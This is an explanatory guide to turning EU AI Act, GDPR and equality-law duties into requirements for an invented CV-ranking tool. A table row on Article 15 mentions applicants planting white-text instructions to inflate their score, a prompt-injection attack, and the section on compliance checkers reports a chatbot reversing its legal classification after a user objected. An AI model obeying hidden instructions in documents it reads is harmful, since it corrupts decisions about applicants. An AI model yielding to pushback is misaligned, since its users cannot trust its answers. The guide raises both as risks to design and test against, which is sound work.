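# Mapping ethical and legal requirements to technical requirements in early AI system design

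## Requirements, specifications and the rules they come from

Requirements engineering is the part of software development in which people work out what a system has to achieve, write it down precisely enough to build from, and check that the finished system achieves it. For AI systems, many of these requirements now come from laws and ethical principles. Mapping those laws and principles to technical requirements means recording which function or quality of the system should meet each duty or principle that applies, and deciding how to check whether it does. Many teams have to begin at the concept stage with a preliminary alignment, which is a mapping made before they have decided the architecture (the system's main components, their tasks and the connections between them).

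Regulations are not written for engineers. Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025), in *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms*, expect the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, to cause developers the same trouble as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. They cite earlier research on the GDPR, which developers struggled to follow partly because they could not relate its norms to anything they would build. This is a common complaint. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, cite a review of research on regulatory compliance in which 96 of the 255 studies that report a challenge name the abstractness of regulations. Article 15 of the AI Act, for example, requires certain systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which is too abstract to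 test.

### A tool that ranks CVs

In an invented example, a small software company wants to sell employers in the European Union a tool that ranks job applicants' CVs. An employer uploads a job description and the applications. The tool scores each CV, sorts the list and marks everyone below a cut-off as a suggested rejection. A recruiter then goes through the list and decides whom to invite. Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider because it develops the system and places it on the market, and the employer is the deployer because it uses the system.

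The applicants never use the tool, but they have the most to lose from it. *Recital 57*, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, warns that recruitment systems may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination, for example against women, certain age groups, people with disabilities or people of certain ethnic origins. The European Commission gives a similar tool, which ranks candidates for employment agencies from their CVs, as an example of a use on the Act's high-risk list. It adds that agency staff may rely heavily on such a system to get through large volumes of applications. An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

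At the concept stage, the team has a one-page statement of purpose, a list of expected users and two rough designs. In one design, a model learns from employers' past hiring decisions how to score CVs. In the other, a language model extracts skills and experience from each CV, and a fixed rule compares them with the job description. The team has no training data or user interface yet, but the statement of purpose already carries legal weight. Under Article 8(1), providers of high-risk systems must meet the Act's requirements in light of the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies, including its context and conditions.

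Large gaps are normal even much later. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues built TERE4AI, a program that reads a system's documentation and tries to fill in 44 facts relevant to its legal position. When they ran it on an existing open-source résumé-ranking tool, 38 of the 44 stayed blank. The program never looks at code, which may have contained some of the missing facts, but a team with one page and two sketches should expect to know less.

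### What the team writes down

A requirement is a statement of what must be true once the system is in use, such as "A recruiter reviews every rejection before the applicant hears of it." This example describes people and their workplace rather than a screen or model. The definition from the engineering body IEEE, which *Requirements Iceberg* (Berry, 2004) reproduces, covers conditions that a user needs and conditions, including legal ones, that a system must meet to satisfy a contract, a standard or another formally imposed document.

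A specification describes system behaviour precisely enough to build and test against: "The tool holds each suggested rejection in a queue and sends the applicant nothing until a logged-in recruiter has opened the CV and pressed 'confirm' or 'reverse'." The architecture might consist of a CV reader, a scoring model, a review screen and a decision log, along with the connections between them. A trace link is a recorded connection between any two of these things, or between one of them and a law or a test. If the team records that the review queue exists because of a particular article of law, anyone who later wants to remove the queue can find out what else that would affect.

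Engineers usually sort requirements into two groups. A functional requirement is something the system must do, such as let a recruiter reverse a rejection. A non-functional requirement concerns how well the system does it, or a quality the system must have, such as accuracy, fairness or security. Glinz (2007), in *On Non-Functional Requirements*, compared thirteen published sources on the term "non-functional requirement", two of which do not define it, and found no consensus. He also showed that rewording a requirement can move the same concern from one group to the other. "The system shall prevent any unauthorized access to the customer data" is non-functional by every definition he collected. So is a version that caps the probability of unauthorised access at one in 100,000. But a requirement that the database grant access only to users who have identified themselves by name and password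 is functional, even though it still concerns security.

For the CV-ranking tool, "The tool treats older applicants fairly" is a non-functional requirement. The functional requirement "The tool deletes dates of birth and graduation years before scoring" is much easier to test, but it is weaker, because a CV listing thirty years of work still reveals the applicant's age. Replacing a quality with a function to make it testable assumes that the function delivers the quality.

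Glinz's remedy is to classify a requirement by the concern that prompted it, whatever its wording. Others would count fewer requirements as non-functional. In *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?*, Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016) studied the requirements that 11 industrial specifications labelled as non-functional or as qualities. They split these into 530 single statements, judged that 75% described the system's behaviour, and conclude that engineers can handle most of them like functional requirements. Two of the researchers did the classifying, and the specifications came from fields like finance and railways, so the figure may not apply to systems that learn. For those systems, *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) cites a finding by Habibullah and colleagues that qualities such as fairness lack agreed definitions and scales,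 and that engineers must often define them for data rather than code. In the design that learns from past hiring decisions, a fairness requirement is largely a requirement on the hiring records.

One obligation often needs both a functional requirement and a quality requirement, and recognizing this matters more for the mapping than how each requirement is labeled. An obligation is one duty taken from a law, with who must act, under what condition and what they must do. Suppose the duty is to let a human override the ranking. A "reverse" button is a function, but hardly anyone will use it if it takes eleven clicks and a manager's password, so the team also needs a requirement on how easy reversal is. *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski, 2025) sketches an AI hiring platform that must give a plain-language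 explanation with every model decision. Producing the explanation is a function, and whether a rejected applicant finds it plain is a quality. The sketch also contains the entry "The system must comply with EU AI Act requirements", which is true but too general to test. The mapping is useful because it turns statements like this into specific requirements like the one about explanations.

### Why a correct specification can still miss its requirement

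In 1997 Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", a paper that still supplies the field's standard account of how these pieces fit together. When it comes to requirements, Zave writes, the environment is "the only thing" that matters: people want a change in the world, and the machine is a means to it. The machine can seldom bring about the change alone. It depends on domain assumptions, things that the team takes to be true of the world in which the system will work. Write K for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirements. The team has finished when it can show that

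K, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R can be proved from what stands to its left. Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, reproduces the full list of conditions: the customer has accepted R; someone has checked that K is true of the environment; S does not constrain the environment and refers only to what the machine shares with it; R can be proved from K and S; and K and S do not contradict each other. The last condition is needed because anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so any requirement could be proved from an inconsistent K and S.

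*A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) illustrates the relation between requirements and specifications with a city park. The requirement is that nobody enters without paying. The specification is that the turnstile unlocks whenever people have inserted more coins than they have made turns. The specification does not cover the fence, so if visitors can climb it, they can enter without paying even though the turnstile works as specified.

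Now the recruiter. The parts are these.

- R: a recruiter reviews every rejection before the applicant hears of it.
- S: the tool shows each suggested rejection on a review screen, with the CV and the reasons for the score, and sends no rejection until a recruiter presses "confirm" or "reverse".
- K: recruiters send rejections only through the tool; they have the time to examine each case and the authority to overrule the ranking; and when they have both, they do examine it.

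S alone implies that every rejection the tool sends comes after a click. If rejections go out by no other route, then every rejection comes after a click. But a person can click without reviewing the CV. To derive R, the team also needs the rest of K, which is the assumption that a person with the CV on screen, time to read it and permission to disagree does read it and decide.

K can easily fail. If a vacancy produces 400 suggested rejections and the recruiter has two hours to review them, each applicant gets 18 seconds. The software still passes all its tests, but the requirement is not met at that employer.

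Godfrey and colleagues tell their students that when the proof fails, at least one of three things is wrong: the requirement is unreasonable, the system does too little, or the team has assumed too little about the environment. The company could weaken R so that recruiters review only the cases near the cut-off, if the law allows it. It could strengthen S, for instance by having the tool release cases in batches small enough for a recruiter to read. Or it could make the assumption true by getting employers to commit to staffing levels, though part of the burden would then fall on people the company does not control. The best choice depends on how likely the assumption is to fail and how much harm would follow.

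Machine learning makes K, S ⊢ R harder to establish for two reasons. The team does not write out the behaviour of a learned model, so S is partly unknown, and K includes assumptions about data that people rarely state. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports simulator tests of an automatic braking system that varied the pedestrians, their clothing and the weather. The car failed to brake properly in some cases with small children, with people crossing from left to right and in bad weather. The system could satisfy its safety requirement under one set of admissible conditions and violate it under another, and each failure exposed something that nobody had written into K, R or S. A ranking model trained on German CVs relies on the same sort of unstated assumption when it is first used for a vacancy in Portugal. Few teams will ever be able to prove K,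 S ⊢ R for a system like this, so it is best read as an argument that a critic can check line by line, supported by test results.

Jureta adds that the relation only determines whether each specification passes or fails. If both rough designs pass, it gives no basis for choosing between the fairer one and the more accurate one, though the team usually wants that comparison once non-functional requirements are involved.

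### Where the requirements come from

A normative source is a law, standard, ethical guideline or stated value from which a team derives requirements. Sources differ in force (the consequences of ignoring them) and in precision (how much they leave the team to decide).

Binding law has the most force but is often vague, because the same article has to cover both a CV-ranking tool and a medical scanner. Harmonised standards are voluntary European standards that tend to be more exact than the law they support. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes the reference to one, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty. Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) note in *From Obligation to Specification* that standards and guidance for the AI Act are still evolving, so many teams have to prepare without them. Ethical guidelines are not binding on their own. The best known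 in Europe are the seven HLEG principles, published in 2019 by the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, and a recital of the AI Act refers to them as non-binding. Requirements can also come from the values that affected people express when asked. A job applicant's request to "tell me which part of the job description I didn't meet" has no legal force as such, but it is close to a functional requirement.

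The sources with the least legal force are sometimes the most useful for deciding what to build. HEREDITARY's *Legal, Ethical, and Regulatory Inventory* (2024), from an EU-funded health-data project, notes that ethics can help in choosing an interpretation where the law is vague or absent. The team should still record which source each requirement came from, because it may forget within months which ones are legal duties. If money runs short, it may decide not to give an applicant the detailed reason they wanted, but it may not skip a legal duty.

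### One row, from source to test

This process produces a traceability matrix, a table of the trace links and their status. Below is one complete entry for the CV-ranking tool, with its fields listed vertically to fit the page. The acceptance criterion is the measure, threshold, population and test the team will use to judge whether the requirements are met.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Normative source | AI Act, Article 14(4)(d), on human oversight (binding law) |
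| Obligation | The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate and proportionate, disregard, override or reverse its output |
| Functional requirement | A recruiter can reverse any suggested rejection before the applicant hears of it |
| Non-functional requirement | A recruiter new to the tool can make a reversal quickly and without help |
| Domain assumptions | Employers give recruiters the time and authority to disagree with the ranking |
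| Specification | The tool holds each suggested rejection until a recruiter confirms or reverses it; a reversal moves the applicant to the shortlist and enters the recruiter's name and the time in the log |
| Design elements | Review screen, decision log (both provisional) |
| Acceptance criterion | 20 recruiters who have never used the tool each reverse 10 planted rejections; they complete at least 190 of the 200 reversals within 30 seconds and without help, and no applicant receives a message before the recruiter's decision |
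| Status | Open: no architecture yet, and no employer has confirmed the assumptions |

The team chose the figures of 30 seconds and 190 out of 200, which are not in the Act, and will have to defend them. The test also doesn't check the domain assumptions, because twenty recruiters in a quiet room can pass it however heavy the workload is at the employers who buy the tool. The assumptions need to be checked separately, perhaps by asking pilot customers now and looking at real review times later.

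A full matrix is long. TERE4AI generated 126 requirements for the open-source résumé-ranking tool from 24 articles of the AI Act alone. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to the law itself, splitting its requirements into smaller ones and linking them to recognised standards and verification activities. Few organisations seem to work like this yet. Lai and colleagues interviewed ten experts and surveyed 15 practitioners, and found that organisations often lacked structured ways to capture obligations, pass legal changes on to projects and keep requirements traceable. These findings are only indicative, because the samples were small and the survey was mostly in German.

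### Who asks for a mapping this early

A provider of a high-risk system must produce technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and put the system through a conformity assessment before placing it on the market. The reasoning is hard to reconstruct afterwards, which is a reason to start recording it during design. Customers may also ask for this information. Di Scala and colleagues imagine a provider describing its system at a deployer's request and getting back an account of how its functions bear on the norms. They insist that such a mapping should not serve as approval of the system, though a buyer could easily read a neat table of article numbers that way.

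Publicly funded research projects often have to give their funder a mapping, or the inventory of rules that precedes one, by a set date. HEREDITARY is building a platform to link health data across Europe for research on brain and gut diseases. Its inventory, due at the end of December 2024, was meant to give a "preliminary overview" of the legal and ethical requirements. The lawyers at KU Leuven who wrote it worked from a planned five-layer architecture and considered two components crucial to their analysis: the network that lets hospitals train models together without pooling their data, and the platform that makes their different data sources compatible. One of the main laws in the inventory, the European Health Data Space Regulation, was still a proposal at the time.

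## Finding out which rules apply to a system that is not yet built

The team needs a list of the laws that apply before it can fill in the first row of its matrix, and that list depends on facts about a tool that doesn't exist yet. A sensible order is to write down the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, settle the organisation's legal role, list the places of use, classify the system, list the provisions that follow, and record every assumption made along the way. The purpose comes before classification because the classification depends on it.

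### Purpose and misuse

Article 3(12) of the AI Act ties a system's intended purpose to what the provider writes in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation, so a brochure can change the system's legal position. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help a provider whose examples or product positioning promote them. If the materials present a system as suitable for almost any use, its intended purpose normally includes the high-risk ones.

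For the CV-ranking tool, the team might write: "The tool scores and ranks applications for one vacancy at an employer in the European Union, using only the text of the CVs and the job description, so that a recruiter can decide whom to invite." The team should also write down what the tool is not for, such as choosing whom to promote or dismiss.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse is, by definition, use outside the intended purpose. A recruiter might confirm 400 suggested rejections at once without opening any of them, or a manager might run current employees' CVs through the tool before a round of redundancies. Neither determines how the Act classifies the tool, but Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess the risks of such misuse, so the team should start listing examples now.

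### Roles and places

The software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer, but these roles can change. Under Article 25(1), another organisation takes on the provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes a system so that it becomes high-risk. A recruitment agency that resells the ranking tool under its own brand would become the provider. The software company would then have to provide the agency with documentation, technical access and information about known limitations, under the amended Article 25(2) reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If white-label sales are at all likely, the team has a reason to write its documentation for readers outside the company.

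The team's list of places needs to name individual EU countries rather than just "the European Union". The AI Act applies in every Member State, but Article 2(11) allows each of them to keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers.

It also needs to know where the jobs are. Suppose an employer in Dublin uses the tool to fill a post in its New York office. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's discretion in hiring. The employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

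The audit compares selection rates between groups. For a tool that selects or rejects candidates, the impact ratio of a group is

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If the tool puts 50 of 200 women and 100 of 300 men above the cut-off, the rates are 25% and 33.3%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.75. The New York law sets no minimum ratio. It requires these figures by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not by age, disability or sexual orientation, which EU equality law also protects. An audit that found no disparities would therefore leave these three characteristics, all named in Recital 57, untested. If the same software is used for vacancies in Dublin and New York, the New York vacancy adds an audit, a publication and a notice to the list of requirements.

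### Classifying the tool

The Act only covers AI systems, which Article 3(1) distinguishes from other software mainly by their ability to infer from their input how to generate outputs. Both rough designs qualify, since one learns how to score and the other uses a fixed rule to compare information from a language model.

The team should check Article 5 of the AI Act first, because it contains the prohibitions. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. A tool that ranks the text of CVs against a job description does none of these.

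Article 6 gives two routes into the high-risk category. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product covered by the EU product laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if that product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The 2026 amendments narrowed this route by excluding AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The CV-ranking tool is not part of any such product.

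Article 6(2) covers the uses that Annex III lists in eight areas, such as education, law enforcement and employment. The tool plainly falls under point 4(a) of Annex III, which names systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular to place targeted job advertisements, to analyse and filter applications, and to evaluate candidates. Point 4(b) covers decisions about people who already have the job, including promotion and dismissal, so it would also apply if the tool were marketed for internal promotions.

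Article 6(3) then allows a provider to exempt a system on the Annex III list if it meets one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

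The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, and Article 6(4) requires it to document its reasoning. But the European Commission reads the conditions narrowly. It considers scoring or ranking data to be more than a narrow procedural task, and producing a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case to be more than preparation. The exemption also excludes any system that profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate personal aspects such as someone's likely performance at work. Scoring job applicants would very likely count as profiling.

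Under the Commission's draft, having a recruiter review every rejection does not take the system out of the high-risk category, because adding a human does not change what the system is for, and the law already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The team would also be unwise to rely on the argument that the language model only extracts skills, which is a clerical job, and that the fixed rule is ordinary software. Under the draft, AI systems that work together are assessed as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The draft describes combinations of AI systems rather than AI joined to a simple rule, but its stated aim is to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk category by splitting up a system.

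Dropping the ranking altogether would change the result. In one of its examples, the European Commission treats a system that organises information from CVs into a searchable database for recruiters as exempt. (The Commission calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the point of Article 6(3) on preparatory tasks, presumably by mistake.) A company that sold a searchable database instead of a ranked list would have far fewer obligations under the Act, but demand for the product may be much lower.

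The European Commission published the draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The vendor also expects market surveillance authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a provider who departs from that reading should have written reasons. The team should note which version it used and check its classification again against the final text. The classification of a tool that ranks candidates is unlikely to change, because the draft includes such a tool among its examples.

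Article 50 sets transparency duties, which can also apply to high-risk systems. Among other things, providers must ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, and must mark synthetic content. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, shortly after the Commission published guidelines on them (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). The duty to tell people about the AI does not apply to the CV-ranking tool because applicants never interact with it, but it would apply if the team added a chatbot that asks applicants about gaps in their CVs.

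### One added feature

Suppose a pilot customer asks for video interviews and a score for each applicant's enthusiasm, inferred from face and voice. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission interprets "workplace" broadly and extends the ban to recruitment, although the article's wording is open to dispute because an applicant isn't at a workplace yet.

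This feature would move the product from a category that carries obligations to one that cannot lawfully be sold. Human oversight and documentation would not make the sale lawful, because the prohibition prevails when a system falls under both Article 5 and Annex III. The date of application would also change, since this ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

The classification depends on details a product manager might not think to mention. The 2025 guidelines limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as facial expressions or voice. If the tool instead inferred enthusiasm from a written transcript, it would not be banned but would still be high-risk. The description "adds interview analysis" is therefore too vague to classify.

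### What a high-risk system has to satisfy

Once the team classifies the tool as high-risk, Articles 8 to 15 set the requirements for the system itself. Each article already raises questions for a team that has two sketches and no code.

| Article | What it requires, in brief | A question for the CV-ranking tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | Compliance with Articles 9 to 15, in light of the intended purpose and the state of the art | Is the statement of purpose specific enough to judge the tool against? |
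| 9 | Risk management throughout the system's life | What happens to a good applicant whom the tool ranks low? |
| 10 | Suitable, representative data, with checks for bias | Whose hiring decisions would the model learn from? |
| 11 | Technical documentation, ready before sale | Who updates it when the design changes? |
| 12 | Automatic logging of events | Which events would allow someone to reconstruct a rejection? |
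| 13 | Information that enables deployers to interpret and use the output | What does a score of 62 mean? |
| 14 | Effective human oversight | Can a recruiter see why the tool ranked someone low, and overrule it? |
| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Can an applicant raise their score with instructions to the language model in white text? |

The two designs produce different lists. Article 10 applies to training, validation and testing data if the developer uses techniques that involve training a model, but only to testing data if it doesn't. The design that learns from past hiring decisions clearly has to meet the requirements for all three. Whether the design with a bought-in language model does is less clear, because someone else trained the model. Article 25(4) also applies to this design and requires the company and the model's supplier to agree in writing on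 the information and technical access the company needs to comply. A team should know this before it chooses a design, because a supplier's refusal to sign could rule this one out.

The provider has further duties outside Articles 8 to 15, including a quality management system, a conformity assessment and registration in an EU database. For recruitment systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Under Article 26, an employer that deploys the tool must assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs, tell workers' representatives before using it in the workplace, and inform applicants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them. The team should add these duties to its list too, because an employer can keep logs only if the tool produces them.

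Who uses the system also affects which duties apply. Article 27 requires public bodies, and private bodies that provide public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system of this kind. An ordinary private employer has no such duty. If the company's first customer is a city council, the council will probably ask it for material for that assessment.

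### When the rules start to apply

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amending regulation of July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to systems on the Annex III list, including the CV-ranking tool. For systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) give late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment bodies as the reasons. By October 2026 the standards bodies had still published only one of the harmonised standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

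The high-risk rules do not apply to a product already on the market on 2 December 2027 unless its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. Launching early to avoid the rules would be a poor plan for a tool whose model the company expects to replace every few months, since any replacement might count as a significant change and make all the requirements apply at once.

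### Laws that apply whatever the classification

The postponement does not affect data protection or equal-treatment law, which apply to the tool from the first real CV. The GDPR requires a legal basis for processing applicants' data and, for such systematic scoring, usually an impact assessment beforehand. It also assigns its own roles, under which the employer will normally be the controller, deciding why and how to process the data, and the software company will act on the employer's instructions. If the company trains its own model on customers' CVs, it probably becomes a controller for that purpose and needs its own legal basis.

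Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The recruiter's review may not be enough to keep the system outside this restriction. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can be such a decision when a lender draws strongly on the score. A recruiter who confirms every suggested rejection in 18 seconds may be drawing just as strongly on the ranking. So whether Article 22 applies may depend on whether recruiters have time to read the CVs, which the human-oversight requirement already assumes.

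EU equality directives prohibit discrimination in access to employment on grounds of sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. They cover indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. If the tool marks applicants down for gaps in employment, it may disadvantage women who have taken time off to raise children, even if it never processes data about applicants' sex. The team will want to measure such effects, but the amended Act permits using sensitive data for this only under strict conditions. Member States implement the directives through national law, which is another reason to name the countries.

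### Online compliance checkers

Instead of doing most of this work, a small company might use a free website that asks about its system and returns a verdict. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) assessed how good these checkers are. They found 45 and selected 12 that were public, reasonably popular and based on the final text of the Act, and that carried out an assessment. Eight were questionnaires, two were chatbots and two analysed technical material such as model documentation. The researchers wrote six scenarios, including one about a provider of CV-screening software, and ran each through the eight questionnaires, producing 48 reports.

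The checkers covered classification much better than the requirements that follow from it. Ten of the 12 covered Article 5 and ten covered Article 6, but only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15. None of the six questionnaires that adapt their questions to earlier answers covered any of those seven articles. For the CV-ranking tool, an adaptive questionnaire would probably return "high-risk", which the team could have learned from point 4(a), and leave out the requirements that involve most of the work.

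The reports were also vague. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedging word such as "may" or "if", compared with roughly 13% to 23% in collections used for research on hedging. As Tao and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison is loose because those collections are largely scientific prose and some legal answers are conditional. More worryingly, only four of the eight questionnaires' reports determined whether the user was a provider or a deployer, and the researchers observed no checker testing whether the user's answers were complete or consistent. One chatbot classified a system as prohibited when using one OpenAI model and as high-risk when using a newer one. A chatbot also changed its classification from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected.

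The study measured which articles the checkers covered and how they worded their reports. It did not establish a correct legal answer for every case, so it doesn't show how often the verdicts were wrong. It also covers tools selected in September 2025, some of which may have improved since. Still, its advice to use a checker for first-pass orientation and not as evidence of compliance seems right. A checker's questions are probably more useful to an early team than its verdict. If nobody on the team can answer a question about whether the system processes biometric data, the team has found a gap in its description of the system.

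### The assumption register

Tao and colleagues suggest that a better report would state the current conclusion, name the unresolved fact and explain how the answer would change once that fact was known. A team can do this for its own list with an assumption register, a table of the facts it has taken as true to decide which rules apply. The table can be long. TERE4AI, a program that reads documentation, left most of its 44 legal facts unknown even for systems that already existed. Six entries for the CV-ranking tool could look like this.

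| No. | Assumed fact | Source | Who confirms it, by when | If it is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | The tool scores and ranks applicants | Statement of purpose | Product owner, 15 January 2027 | Most requirements from Articles 8 to 15 may fall; those from the GDPR and equality law stay |
| A2 | The tool reads text only, never video or audio | Both rough designs | Product owner, 15 January 2027 | Stop and check Article 5 before any further design work |
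| A3 | The company trains its own scoring model | One of the rough designs | Lead engineer, 26 February 2027 | Requirements on training data may fall; those on testing data stay; add a supplier agreement |
| A4 | Every customer is a private employer that provides no public services | Sales plan | Head of sales, before the first pilot contract | Add support for customers' fundamental rights assessments |
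| A5 | No customer fills jobs in New York City | Nobody has asked | Pilot customers, in writing, 29 January 2027 | Add data exports for the yearly bias audit |
| A6 | Applicants never interact with the tool | Statement of purpose | Product owner, 26 February 2027 | Add a notice that applicants are dealing with AI |

"Nobody has asked" is a legitimate source to record for a fact. Someone in a position to know the fact should confirm it, often a customer or a salesperson rather than an engineer or a lawyer. The deadline for confirming it should come before the decision that depends on it. Learning in June that the tool will process video is of little use if the company signed a contract for it in March.

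Each requirement in the traceability matrix should list the numbers of the assumptions it depends on. If the lead engineer reports in February that the company will buy a language model after all, the team can search the matrix for A3 and find every requirement on training data. It should mark these for review rather than delete them, because Article 10 may still apply in full and some may also be based on equality law. The domain assumptions from the first section, such as recruiters having time to read, can go in the same register because they need the same checks and, as *SCHUFA* suggests, how people work can also affect which law applies.

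## Breaking a law into single obligations

An article of law is too large for one row of a traceability matrix, and a numbered paragraph usually is too. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues count ten separate norms in Article 10(2) of the AI Act, which covers data for training and testing. If the CV-ranking company gave that paragraph one row and marked it "met" after checking the hiring records for bias, the matrix would not show whether anyone had documented where the records came from or looked for gaps in them, which the paragraph also requires.

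Even a single sentence of a law can contain several obligations. Galli, Raulino Dal Pont and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching the AI Act... with AI*, had a language model pick out the sentences of the Act that impose a duty or a prohibition. It kept about 630 sentences and found 862 obligations in them. The total depends on how the analyst divides the text and which articles are in scope. *An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements* (2024) lists 118 requirements on providers from the draft Act but leaves out Article 14, on human oversight, so a company that relied on this list would have no entry for the recruiter's "reverse" button.

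### From a paragraph to a list of duties

The extraction has five steps.

1. Split the text into sentences and lettered points. Keep each lettered point together with the words that introduce it, because it rarely makes sense alone.
2. Decide whether each piece states a duty at all. The word "shall" does not settle this. Article 6(2) provides that the systems in Annex III "shall be considered to be high-risk", which changes their legal status but tells nobody to do anything. Of the 729 sentences that Galli and colleagues' model sorted, about 74 were of this kind.
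3. Mark the parts of each duty: the addressee (who must act), the modality (must, may or must not), the condition under which it applies, the action, the object of the action, and any exception.
4. Look up the defined terms and follow the cross-references, then correct the marks from step 3.
5. Record the article, paragraph and point, the exact wording, and the date of the version used.

The text often leaves out parts of an obligation, which makes step 3 harder. Galli and colleagues distinguish obligations of action, which require someone to do something, from obligations of being, which require something to be in a certain state. "The provider shall keep the logs" would be an obligation of action. "The system shall be secure" would be an obligation of being, and the reader has to work out who must make it secure.

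### Article 14(3) and the CV-ranking tool

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system. It allows either or both of two types of measure. Under point (a), the provider identifies measures and builds them into the system before sale, when this is technically feasible. Under point (b), the provider identifies, before sale, measures that are appropriate for the deployer to carry out. For the CV-ranking tool, Article 14(3) and the provisions connected to it create five duties.

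| No. | Source | Addressee | Modality and condition | Action and object | In the CV-ranking tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H1 | Art. 14(3), opening words; Art. 16(a) | Provider | Must | Make oversight measures fit the risks, autonomy and context | Closer review for suggested rejections than for the order of the shortlist |
| H2 | Art. 14(3), opening words; Art. 16(a) | Provider | Must, with a choice of (a), (b) or both | Ensure oversight through these types of measure | A list of what the company builds and what it leaves to employers |
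| H3 | Art. 14(3)(a) | Provider | Must, for built-in measures, when technically feasible | Identify the measures and build them in before sale | Review screen, "reverse" button |
| H4 | Art. 14(3)(b); Art. 13(3)(d) | Provider | Must, for measures left to the deployer | Identify the measures before sale and describe them in the instructions | "Give recruiters time to read each CV before they confirm a rejection" |
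| H5 | Art. 26(1) and (2) | Deployer | Must | Follow the instructions; assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | The employer names and trains the recruiters who review rejections |

No row has the system as its addressee, because software cannot bear a legal duty. H1 comes from an obligation of being. The sentence requires the measures to be commensurate but does not state who must make them so. Galli and colleagues use this sentence as an example and infer that the deployer is responsible. That seems wrong, or at least incomplete, because the provider identifies the measures under both (a) and (b), and Article 16(a) requires the provider to ensure that the system meets Articles 9 to 15. If the company followed their inference, it would move H1 to the employers' list and nobody on the team would work on it.

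H4 and H5 also affect the domain assumption that recruiters have time to read, which the specification for the review screen relies on. If the company writes this into its instructions as an oversight measure, employers have a legal duty to use the tool accordingly. But Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for oversight, so the company can't dictate how many recruiters an employer hires, and it still has to check whether the assumption holds.

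### Why legal text resists this treatment

*Addressing Legal Requirements in Requirements Engineering* (Otto and Antón, 2007) surveys fifty years of attempts to make legal text usable for building systems. Otto and Antón found more than 150 publications and discussed 38. Most of the difficulties they describe also appear in the AI Act.

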